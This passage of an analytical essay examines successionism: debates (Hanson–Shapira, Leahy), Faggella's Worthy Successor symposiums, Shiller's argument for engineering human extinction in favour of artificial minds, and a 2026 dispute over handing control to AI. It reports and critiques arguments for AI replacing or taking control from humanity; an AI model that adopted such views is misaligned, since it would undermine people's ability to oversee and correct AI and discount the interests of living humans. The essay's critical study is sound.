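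Leahy's vacuum question couldn't have shown whether Verdon would accept replacement, because a collapsing vacuum would destroy machines as well as people. A successionist and an opponent of AI would both want to prevent it. To tell the two apart, Leahy would have had to ask Verdon what he thought of a growing civilisation of machines with no humans in it. About five weeks earlier, Lex Fridman had come closer to asking this, and Verdon had talked about people merging with AI.

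It is also hard to tell how much of Verdon and Leahy's disagreement would remain if they agreed on the facts. Mowshowitz thinks that he, Verdon and Leahy have "remarkably similar" models of how the world works, and says Leahy noticed this too. Their opposite policies may therefore reflect different values, but they could also come from the remaining differences in their models, which Mowshowitz says are important enough to change key decisions. Whether defenders can keep up with attackers is a factual question, and someone confident that they can might favour open technology while sharing Leahy's values.

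Some evidence suggests that e/acc's supporters saw their disagreement with the doomers as factual. In September 2023 Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, debated Verdon, Bayeslord and other supporters in a live audio session on X. In his introduction to the recording, Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), he summarises their position as a forecast. They think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity, because that would break their rule that accelerating a new technology always has the highest expected value for humanity. Shapira is an opponent, and they might put it differently. If his summary is right, their argument was circular, because the rule holds only if AI is not an exception, which is what they were using it to show. But the rule judges technology by what is best for humanity, which is not how a successionist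 would judge it.

### Hanson and Shapira on extinction

Shapira later started his own podcast, Doom Debates, and in July 2024 he hosted Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The announced question of *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) was "Is Near-Term Extinction From AGI Plausible?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. Shapira put his p(doom) at about 50% and Hanson put his below 1%. The debate continued Hanson's 2008 argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky about "foom", the idea that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it soon overpowers everybody else.

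Hanson's case for the low figure appears in Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), which includes a lightly edited transcript of about 30% of the debate. Hanson argued that all of the following would have to happen:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself until it is many orders of magnitude stronger.
2. People fail to notice this and stop it.
3. The system improves across a broad range of abilities.
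4. It has goals, makes plans and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey the people who made it.
6. Its values have moved away from theirs.
7. No other AI notices its attempt to take power and opposes it.

If each of these has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%.

Shapira objected that the items aren't independent. A system that has its own goals and has become vastly more capable than people is probably one that people failed to monitor, so anyone who grants some of the items should raise the probability of the others. He is right about the arithmetic, since if the first item has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the total is about 27%. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to say what common cause links them. Shapira thought it was intelligence, which he sees as a single ability that engineers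 can increase far beyond the human level inside one machine. Hanson thinks people owe their power mainly to culture, the ability to copy and accumulate what others have worked out, so he doesn't expect one machine to become far more capable than the rest of the world.

They also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Hanson thought AGI might be a century away, and planned to watch how fast AI took over jobs. Shapira compared this to a species of tiger that notices the Industrial Revolution and has a few decades to respond, but adapts by evolution, over hundreds of thousands of years.

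Both percentages are forecasts, but of different events. Hanson's seven items describe a sudden seizure of power by one AI. Shapira wrote afterwards that his claim "doesn't require the foom to happen at a certain rate", and that years or even decades would be fast enough. He fears that AIs which don't share human values will disempower people and stop responding to their commands. If millions of AIs gradually acquired the world's jobs, property and political power over thirty years, that could fulfil Shapira's prediction without matching Hanson's list. So Hanson could expect something like that future and still put his figure below 1%.

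Hanson revealed what he does expect by repeatedly using the word "descendants". When Shapira asked whether there was a lot of room above human intelligence, Hanson said, "Definitely our descendants will be vastly more capable than us." Later Shapira asked whether AIs that could pursue any goal someone gave them might soon get much better at it. Hanson replied that "eventually our descendants will be better at identifying, understanding, and completing goals". Shapira then pointed out that machines have overtaken animals at most things engineers set out to improve, such as transport. Hanson said for a third time that our descendants would be far better than we are.

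Shapira had asked about machines each time. He did notice the word "descendants", and said, "But it's not just our descendants." He could then have turned the debate towards values by asking whether these descendants would be human, and whether Hanson would mind if they weren't. Instead he said that progress could happen very fast, and the two men returned to how quickly a brain can improve.

Hanson and Shapira came close to the value question again when they discussed whether law could protect people in a society of AIs. Hanson argued that it could, since travellers already rely on law abroad and check a country's crime rate rather than whether its people share their values. Shapira mentioned his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, and asked about societies in which the law stops protecting a weaker group. Hanson accepted that this can happen, and said it was a reason to put people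 and AIs under the same legal, financial and political systems, so that AIs would be more likely to "feel ties to us and not try to kill us all". So he doesn't treat killing everyone alive as an acceptable way for descendants to take over. He and Shapira disagreed here about a factual matter, whether shared institutions would restrain a much stronger group, on which the historical record is grim.

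Shapira says he uses debates to look for the crux, the belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* ends by naming two cruxes, whether a single mind can become vastly superhuman and whether economic data would give enough warning. Both are forecasts, and the question of whether replacement would be bad is also missing from the ten main topics Shapira lists in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, though he had prepared for it. Three days earlier, he had released Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024), an episode on how he planned to approach Hanson, and one of its first topics was a "Value-Extinction Spectrum".

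A debater who is busy disputing the other side's numbers can easily miss a disagreement about values. Even if Hanson had been right on both of Shapira's cruxes, so that AI advanced slowly and everyone saw it coming, the two men might still have disagreed about whether to welcome the result. We can't be certain, because Shapira never asked Hanson to suppose that the descendants were machines and no humans remained.

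### The argument from descent

Hanson's choice of word reflects an argument he has made for years, for instance in his essay "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Later generations always differ from their ancestors, and over enough time they differ enormously, in their values as well as their abilities.
2. People mostly accept this. They don't regard it as a catastrophe that their distant descendants will live in ways they would find strange or even repugnant.
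3. AIs are descendants of human culture, since people build them and train them on what people have written and done.
4. So a future in which AIs replace humans resembles the change that happens between generations anyway, and people who accept one should be able to accept the other.

The first step is well supported. A medieval farmer would probably be shocked by how little most Europeans now care about God, rank and obedience to parents, but most of the farmer's descendants think the change was an improvement. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, a speaker called Robin, evidently Hanson, attributes the change to wealth. He says that farming forced people to adopt values such as hierarchy and obedience, and that as they have grown richer they have partly returned to the habits of foragers, with more travel, art and democracy. His most confident prediction is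 that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances".

The other speaker, Katja, thinks this mixes up two kinds of change. She enjoys broccoli, and also values eating food she enjoys. She wouldn't mind if her tastes changed, but she doesn't want to stop caring about having food she likes. On her view, a lot of what changed between the farmer and us could be like a change in her taste for broccoli. Parents in both periods wanted their children to thrive, but their beliefs about whether obedience would help changed. If the deeper values have stayed much the same, we have no experience of losing them, so history gives us no reason to be relaxed about it.

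Robin asked for an example of a change that worried her, and Katja suggested AIs that just want to make a profit. He answered that people today want to make a profit too. They do, but hardly anyone wants only that. A shopkeeper wants a profit so that she can pay the rent, see her friends and send her daughter to college. Without those, she would wonder why she was still opening the shop. An AI that wanted only profit would have this human motive without anything that gives it a point, so the example supports Katja's side more than Robin's.

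The third step depends on what "descendant" means. Ordinarily a descendant is someone's child, grandchild and so on. If we widen the word to include whatever a culture produces, AIs qualify, but so do corporations, and few people would be consoled if humanity died out and its corporations survived. Hanson can answer that AIs, unlike corporations, will be minds, and that culture is what made humans special. That is a serious answer, but it relies on what the AIs will be like, so he could no longer defend replacement just by pointing out where they came from.

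### How a definition changes the figure

Someone's stated risk of extinction can depend heavily on whether they count AIs as descendants. Suppose two forecasters give the same odds for the next two centuries: a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone, a 40% chance that AIs gradually take over while people have fewer children until none are left, and a 50% chance that humans survive. One thinks of humanity as a biological species and puts the risk of extinction at 50%. The other thinks of it as a line of descent that includes AIs, so they don't count the gradual takeover as extinction and put the risk at 10%.

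A forecaster could even argue that AIs that had killed everyone would be humanity's descendants, in the way that a prince who murders the king is still his son. The forecaster could then state a zero risk of extinction while giving a 10% chance that AIs murder everyone. Hardly anyone would say this, because most people who use the argument from descent want the change to be peaceful. But it shows that the argument is only about what survives, and not about how the people who didn't survive were treated.

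Hanson can get below 1% just by multiplying his seven items, but his talk of descendants is relevant to how people use that number. A worried reader who hears that a well-known economist puts the risk of doom under 1% will probably conclude that he expects human beings to be around for a long time. To find out whether he does, the reader would have to ask him separately how likely it is that all of our descendants will be artificial.

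### What ordinary descendants inherit

One reply to the argument is that ordinary descendants inherit far more from us than AIs would. A child has a human body, gets hungry and tired, feels fear and affection, and depends on adults for almost two decades. These things limit how strange each generation can become. The farmer and the atheist great-great-grandchild both fall in love, grieve for their parents and dislike being humiliated. An AI has no such inheritance, only whatever its designers' training methods happen to produce, and nobody knows yet how widely the results can vary.

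A defender of Hanson can point out that language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, full of love and grief, so they may inherit more of our culture than any one child does. But you can learn what people care about without caring about it yourself. A skilled swindler knows what his victims love and uses that knowledge to rob them. So the amount of human writing an AI has read is good evidence of how well it understands us, but much weaker evidence that it shares our concerns.

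The comparison also leaves out how one generation gives way to the next. Parents would grow old and die whether or not they had children, and most know their grandchildren. Each generation usually wants the next one to exist. If AIs replaced us by force, they would kill people who could have gone on living. If they replaced us peacefully, some people would still be the last to grow up, with no younger humans to look after them or remember them. Some might not mind, but their position would be very different from an ordinary grandparent's.

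The most direct reply is that people may object to bad human descendants too. Dwarkesh Patel made this reply to Richard Sutton, pointing out that the Nazis were human. If we learned that our great-grandchildren would bring back slavery, we would try to prevent it, even though values always change, and it would be worse because they were our own family. So the second step of Hanson's argument is too strong. People accept that the future will be different because they expect most of the differences to be harmless or good, and they would stop accepting it if they knew otherwise.

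Hanson's argument survives in a weaker form, as a test of consistency. If someone is horrified by a future in which AIs work all the time, have no interest in music and expand across the galaxy, Hanson can ask whether they would be equally horrified if humans lived that way in ten thousand years. If they would, they object to the way of life, and should worry about human descendants as well as AIs. If they wouldn't, they object to the AIs not being human, and share the partiality for humans that Bernard Williams defended. Either answer is respectable. The test helps people find out what they value, but it can't show that they should approve of a future that horrifies them whether AIs or humans live in it.

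### Successors that merge with us, or that don't get bored

Leahy had debated a view similar to Hanson's in 2023, when he and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach discussed AI risk. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, which also hosted that debate, Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilisation and that no individual human could get very far alone. He thought AGI might become part of everything in the world, including people's minds and bodies. Even if intelligence has always belonged to civilisation, it doesn't follow that people would lose little if civilisation moved to better hardware. A choir can sing harmonies that no one singer can produce, but it would still be a loss if all the singers died and a recording carried on.

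Bach's expectation that AI will spread into human minds also makes the value question harder to ask. If people and AIs merge, there may be no moment at which one replaces the other, and so nothing definite to approve or regret. This is a forecast, like Larry Page's by the pool, and Leahy could dispute it on the evidence, since he thought the future would be bad by default and that a good one would take deliberate work. To find out whether Leahy and Bach also differed in their values, someone would have to ask Bach to suppose that the merging never happened and the machines went on without us.

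Shapira reached the question of successors much faster in a debate with Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who is friendlier to the idea of AI superseding humanity. According to the chapter list Shapira published with the recording, he asked for Lumpenspace's p(doom) after four and a half minutes, and two minutes later they were discussing "worthy successors", AIs good enough to deserve to take over. After another two minutes they returned to what AIs will be like, arguing about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Shapira labels this their core disagreement, and they spent most of the remaining 45 minutes on it and on related predictions, such as whether a superintelligence could build microscopic robots without anyone noticing.

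Shapira asked Lumpenspace whether greater intelligence leads to morality. Lumpenspace said no, and claimed only that a new intelligence "will not have boring goals". For the same reason, Lumpenspace thinks no superintelligence will fill the universe with paperclips. "Boring" expresses both a forecast that a clever enough mind would get tired of paperclips and a value judgement that a universe full of them would be a poor one. Shapira presumably agrees with the value judgement, as would nearly everybody who fears AI.

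This debate about whether AI should supersede us turned out to depend largely on whether a superintelligence can get bored. If researchers found that it can't, and that a machine might contentedly make paperclips forever, Lumpenspace would have a reason to fear the machine without changing any values. That finding would weaken Hanson's reassurance less, at least to the extent that it rests on AI being descended from us, because our culture would still have produced the machine.

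## The Worthy Successor meetings, where replacement is defended openly

Daniel Faggella starts with the question of successors, which Leahy and Shapira reached late in their debates or left quickly. He runs Emerj, which does market research on AI, and hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*. In 2025 he held two symposiums, in San Francisco and New York, on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so good that people ought to want it to take over from them.

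### San Francisco and New York

The San Francisco meeting took place in June 2025, in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) reports that about 100 people came. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes Faggella's description of the attendees on LinkedIn, as founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Faggella was the host and was praising his own event, so his description is weak evidence of who was there.

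Faggella told Wired that he organised the event because people at the big laboratories know that AGI "is likely to end humanity" but have incentives not to talk about it. His forecast is as grim as that of many campaigners who want to stop AI. His word alone does not establish that the laboratories' staff share this forecast and are hiding it.

Kylie Robison's report for Wired describes three talks. Ginevra Davis, the essayist who found something like awe in Musk's boot-loader post, doubted that anyone could translate human values into AI. She proposed "cosmic alignment", or building AI that can look for deeper values than people have found so far. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson said that if value lies in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is a gamble, because people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't. Faggella, who spoke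 last, said humanity has a responsibility to design its successor and called the current race to build AGI reckless.

The New York meeting took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Some of them may have come out of curiosity, without agreeing with the speakers.

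Samuel heard the most radical remarks afterwards, over cocktails on a hotel balcony. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them, and said "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it". This is close to Robin Hanson's argument from descent, except that the researcher explicitly accepted human extinction, which nobody had asked Hanson about. A biologist at the same table hoped people would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group to make it through the change. Other guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue. Because of the condition on names, nobody can ask the researcher or the biologist whether they meant it. Samuel's report is good evidence that some people inside AI companies hold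 such views, but not of how many do.

One keynote speaker, Brad Carson, disagreed with the audience. Carson is a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army who now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, adding that "there is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Carson had considered the dangers of AI at length. Faggella interviewed him a month later for a series on US-China relations, and The Trajectory's *AGI Competition with Civility and Understanding* (2025) describes him as favouring responsibility and restraint over an arms race.

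In his first sentence Carson says what he wants, and in his second he says that people can have it. Faggella rejects both. He doubts that humans will keep much control over AGI, which is a forecast, and he would think it a waste if they did, which is a value judgement. If researchers proved that people could keep superintelligence as a tool forever, Carson would be delighted, while Faggella would think humanity was preventing something much better than itself from existing.

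### What would make a successor worthy

Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's written definition of a worthy successor as an entity that surpasses the whole of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, but a successor could have all of them and still be cruel.

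Faggella set a stricter standard in San Francisco, where he named two traits, consciousness and "autopoiesis". Biologists coined the second term for a living thing's ability to keep producing itself, but he uses it for the ability to keep evolving and finding new kinds of experience and value. A brilliant machine that felt nothing would not meet this standard, though it might meet the written one.

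Neither standard requires the successor to be kind to humans, but Faggella cares how humans would fare. He said on the podcast Sutner co-hosts that humanity would probably "fade out" not long after AGI arrived, that the bigger question was whether this would happen in a friendly way, and that people might at least secure "a nice way of bowing out". But he treats their fate as a question about the transition, separate from whether the successor deserves to take over.

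In New York he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. Samuel's account of the talk shows how much the comparison assumes:

1. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity matters as its carrier, and may not be the best one.
3. AI could carry consciousness much further, and could experience kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine.
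4. So people should let AI take over, even if humanity ends.

Many of Faggella's critics would accept the first of these, including Musk, at least when he called human consciousness a flicker of light. The second is much less plausible. Nobody minds if a torch burns out once it has lit another, because a torch is useful only for its flame. People don't think of their children this way, and a mother whose son died wouldn't be consoled to learn that someone else had become conscious. The comparison also gives no reason for humans to disappear, because a torch can go on burning after it lights another. It supports making conscious AIs, but Faggella needs another reason to accept losing the people.

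His reason is that the successor could reach higher goods than people can. The usual argument for this starts by comparing humans with simpler animals. A frog can't enjoy a novel or fall in love, which is partly why most people think a human life matters more than a frog's. If a frog is missing so much, humans may be too. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some future beings might deserve priority over humans, as humans do over frogs. He considers the possibility that they would have far more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure, on which classical utilitarians base moral standing. But he notes that people ordinarily treat human moral standing as "full", meaning that it can't go any higher. If that is right, a superintelligence might live better than we do without its life counting for more than ours.

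Humans would also have difficulty checking whether the goods Faggella has in mind are higher than ours. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both prefer it. No human has experienced Faggella's goods, so none of us could apply Mill's test before handing over the world. A person gradually enhanced by technology might be able to, since they would remember ordinary human life and could tell the rest of us whether the new experiences were better. So anyone who takes the higher goods seriously has a reason to try enhancement before replacement, and to preserve some ordinary humans who can learn the results.

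Faggella opposes building an unworthy successor. An AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would put out the flame, which by his standards may be the worst thing that could happen. He can therefore agree with people who fear extinction that the laboratories are moving too fast, and support the same restraints on them. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) interviewed him about which kinds of succession to avoid and which to hope for. Someone who heard only Faggella's warnings about the AGI race could easily mistake him for an ordinary opponent of it. The disagreement would appear only if a laboratory showed that its AI was conscious, creative and likely to flourish for billions of years, because most of his allies would still object and he would not.

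Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, also features people who think quite differently from him. By early 2026 it had released 24 interviews in its Worthy Successor series, including one with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the dangers of advanced AI. The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* (2025) describes the successor as a civilisation that has grown wiser with AI's help. Carson could accept that kind of successor, because people might still be part of it.

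### Derek Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

Faggella relies on images and large hopes, but the philosopher Derek Shiller had already put a case for replacement into careful steps. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should one day arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. His argument needs five premises:

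1. People will be able to create artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally. The creatures could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and appreciate mathematics.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty, prejudice and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can make future generations much better off without giving up too much themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
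4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures would turn the same land, energy and materials into more well-being than humans would.
5. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort, so the cost to living people would be low.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and spend the resources on them.

The Future Beneficence Principle is the only moral principle among the five, and Shiller defends it with a case most people find easy. Suppose we burn fossil fuels for our own profit and leave a much hotter world. Our choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born into the hotter world would never have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that we made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most of us still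 think it would be wrong to burn the fuel, so we must think the well-being of future generations matters even when our choice decides who they will be.

Shiller then argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we should make it much better for a small sacrifice. In both cases, different people will exist depending on what we choose, so we can't say that the first choice harms particular people while the second merely fails to help them. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

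This last point shows that benefits to the future must count for something, but they might count for less than harms. Someone could think it a serious wrong to leave a ruined planet and merely generous to leave a paradise. Shiller leaves room for this view by calling replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do" rather than a duty.

He also doesn't commit to a theory of why future well-being matters, and he hardly needs to. Suppose the same resources could support either one human with a well-being of 50 or ten artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. The creatures do better whether a theory counts total well-being (900 to 50) or average well-being (90 to 50).

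Shiller answers several objections. Some people think struggle and failure make life meaningful. He replies that designers could include the right amount of both, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly that amount by luck. Others would rather improve humans, but he says it is probably easier to design a new creature than to repair one that didn't evolve to be easy to fix, and that improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. He also answers the argument that humans are worth keeping for the sake of variety, saying that artificial creatures could be even more varied.

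Shiller's reply about variety weakens his conclusion, however. He allows that people could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. Humanity would then survive, so his argument would support displacement, in which AI holds nearly all the resources, rather than replacement. His fourth premise also weakens the conclusion. Shiller has in mind humans and artificial creatures competing for resources on one planet, but if the creatures can live in space, they could leave the Earth to us while giving up almost nothing, as Sutton's successors could.

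Much of the usual fear of AI is about Shiller's second premise. Developers currently train an AI and then find out what its character is, rather than choosing each trait. Shiller thinks "there is something selfish" about worrying that artificial creatures cleverer than us would be hard to predict and control. But people who can't predict or control their creations also can't be sure they have made them caring and wise. Someone could accept all of Shiller's ethics and still campaign against superintelligence because they expect it to be much worse than the creatures he describes.

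### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

On both Shiller's and Faggella's views, replacing humans with machines that weren't conscious would be a disaster, however clever the machines were. Shiller argues briefly that machines could be conscious. The evidence suggests that neurons control our behavior, and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so it should be possible to build something that behaves as we do. We already credit animals with experiences when they behave like us because of similar processes, and he thinks we should treat machines the same way.

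Current AI makes this argument harder to use. A language model learns to talk about feelings from the writing of people who have them, so it would probably produce much the same sentences whether or not it felt anything. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, similarly discussed on Faggella's podcast how fluent chatbots can convincingly act conscious without being conscious. Shiller's appeal to similar processes helps a little, but people don't agree on which similarities matter.

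Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious, but he rightly warns sceptics that this doubt does not settle the moral question. Someone whose only objection to replacement is that the machines might feel nothing would have to support it if scientists proved that the machines did feel.

Until then, the uncertainty is a strong reason to keep humans around. Suppose experts were 90% sure that the successors were conscious. Replacing humanity would carry a 10% chance of leaving a universe in which nobody feels anything, with no one left to correct the mistake. Keeping people alive alongside the successors would prevent that, and the successors would give up very little.

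### Consent and the last humans

Living people haven't agreed to any of this, and most would be horrified. Shiller says he isn't justifying force or asking anybody to commit suicide. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. So he doesn't defend what Musk says he heard from Page.

But it is hard to see how humanity could go extinct if everyone may have children. Suppose 99% of people chose artificial offspring and the remaining 1%, about 80 million people, kept having large families. If their population grew by half each generation, it would reach eight billion in about 340 years. To "engineer" extinction, someone would have to persuade almost every community on Earth, including the most religious, and keep persuading their descendants. If persuasion failed, the planners would have to use force or accept that humans will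 remain.

Faggella has a different problem, because he expects humanity to fade out and doubts that people will have much control over it. If he is right, nobody will be able to consent. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which conflicts with his own forecast in the same way.

A peaceful end could also be worse for people than Shiller supposes. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to imagine living out a normal life while knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. He thought many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worth doing, and that we depend on there being people after us more than we notice.

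Shiller replies that the last humans needn't despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Danaher makes a stronger case for this kind of comfort in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by ensuring that "human-like lives" continue after we die. A composer, for example, might be glad to think that AIs who loved music would play her work in a thousand years.

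Danaher gives people a reason to create artificial offspring but no reason to stop having human ones. His argument also depends on the offspring being like us. Faggella hopes for a successor that enjoys goods we can't imagine. Such a being might have no more interest in the composer's work than we have in the croaking of frogs, so a successor closer to his description would offer the last humans less comfort.

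### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller thinks people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, and he compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams's defence of partiality towards humans is the natural reply. The LessWrong essay *Alignment and Succession* goes further and defends such partiality without offering any objective justification. On this view, you don't need to prove that your species deserves to survive, just as you don't need to prove that your daughter does.

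A commenter objects that this is a form of "might makes right", in which humans happen to have the might because they exist now. If so, the same philosophy would justify AIs replacing us once they became stronger. Anyone who tries to avoid this by specifying what makes a being valuable must accept that AIs might have more of it.

The commenter is right about the second half of this dilemma but not the first. A father who would protect his daughter from a stronger attacker doesn't think strength decides who is right, and he wouldn't change his mind if he lost the fight. Likewise, people loyal to humanity can say that a powerful AI would be able to replace them while denying that this would make replacement acceptable.

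But this kind of loyalty gives humans little reason to stop happy AIs from living somewhere else. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, has suggested a bargain in which current human values would govern the region of space around us and AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. *There are two moral worldviews*, also on LessWrong, makes a similar proposal to divide the reachable universe among people according to the pace of change they are comfortable with.

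If both sides kept such a bargain, Faggella would get nearly everything he wants and Carson would lose very little, so their disagreement about values would matter far less in practice. Whether a superintelligence would keep its promise to leave us one small region is a question of forecasting, and the one people who fear AI are most pessimistic about.

### "More valuable to whom?"

Samuel disputes an earlier step in the successionists' reasoning. They think people should accept being wiped out if a more valuable species can take their place, and she asks, "But more valuable to whom?" She argues that value is always value to someone, not value from "some cosmic vantage point", and that "we're valuable to us".

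This is a good reply to Faggella's talk of "cosmic questions" and to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe. The universe has no preference about who lives in it. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram raised a related doubt as a guest on Faggella's podcast, where he argued that ideas such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may not apply beyond the present human context. If he is right, nobody can say that a superintelligence's goods would be better or worse than ours.

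Samuel's point works less well against Shiller, because Shiller's artificial creatures would be someone too, and their happy lives would be valuable to them. His argument requires only that it be better if the beings who come after us live well rather than badly, which doesn't depend on the universe caring about anything.

Samuel could answer that creatures who never exist don't miss anything. Deciding against replacement would leave no disappointed AIs, while going ahead would take away something that billions of people cared about, the continuation of humanity. Many people find this convincing, but the same reasoning applies to the hotter planet. If we burn the fuel, the people who would have lived in the cooler world will never exist to miss it, and we still think we shouldn't burn it. Anyone who dismisses the artificial creatures because they don't exist yet has to explain why the people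 of the cooler world should count.

The most likely explanation is that we care about having human descendants and want them to do well, but have no such wish for machines that nobody has built. That preference is reasonable, but it is partiality again. Samuel's objection therefore can't defeat Shiller's argument without relying on loyalty to one's own kind. Her phrase "we're valuable to us" already expresses some of that loyalty.

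Faggella told his New York audience that people could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask the cosmic questions instead. Samuel and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, reject both options. Samuel quotes Pope Leo's call "to remain profoundly human" as an example of humanism that values people as they are now, and Vallor calls the older view of this kind "the naive version of humanism". Samuel points out that humans have always changed themselves, and that even farming altered the shape of our jaws. Vallor argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that people have to keep deciding what to make of themselves. She thinks today's AI can't do this for them, and is a poor candidate for humanity's heir, because it reflects what humans have already said and done.

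Vallor's description of current AI could become out of date, since Faggella is talking about machines nobody has built yet, but her view of humans wouldn't be affected. But if people are free to decide what they become, some will decide they are happy for humanity to end, as the researcher on the hotel balcony did. Vallor and Samuel can reply that his right to decide this for himself doesn't let him decide it for the other eight billion people.

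## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

People who agree that human extinction would be a catastrophe can still disagree about whether humans should stay in charge. Suppose engineers built a superintelligence that was wise, kind and certain never to harm anyone. Some people would gladly let it run the world, while others would want humans to keep the final say, even if humans governed worse. The two groups look like allies as long as the argument is about whether AI will kill everyone, because both want to prevent that.

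In the second half of 2026, supporters and critics of handing control to AI began to argue with each other. The critics called the supporters' position "handoverism".

### Plan A

The argument grew out of *AI 2040*, a plan for keeping humanity alive that the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, had ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new one, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the rival powers can destroy each other's computing hardware if the deal breaks down. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say the scenario describes what they think should happen, not what they predict.

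Their reasons for wanting the plan are mostly forecasts. They think companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and they don't expect humans to keep effective control of it if the race goes on. They also worry that if a company did align its AIs, a tiny group of people, or even one person, might control the world's only army of superintelligences. Someone who wants humans to rule forever could accept all of this and support the treaty.

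The end of the scenario is more divisive. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes it as people willingly handing over "all the power" to virtuous AIs. In an online discussion, a co-author of the scenario wrote that people should mostly be handing things over to the AIs by that point, if the AIs are good enough at philosophy, but that making them so might be very difficult. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that the plan spreads power widely and keeps "the whole thing reversible". The two descriptions may fit different stages of the plan. Governments can reverse a treaty, but once AIs hold ultimate control, people can take it back only if the AIs let them.

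Scott Alexander, who helped to set out the plan, offered it in *Introducing Plan A* as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres, for example, Alexander says readers should ask what final outcome the politician expects and whether it is as good as Plan A. The test is useful, but it requires people to compare final outcomes, which they can't do without deciding how much it matters who is in charge.

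### Alexander's letter to Steven Pinker

Alexander soon made such a comparison himself, in a letter mostly about other matters. He had publicly challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* on 26 September, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He objected that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can keep growing from animals to humans to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

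On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just before it reaches the human level. He added that AIs which translate well also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This dispute is about facts, and it continued on 23 November, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

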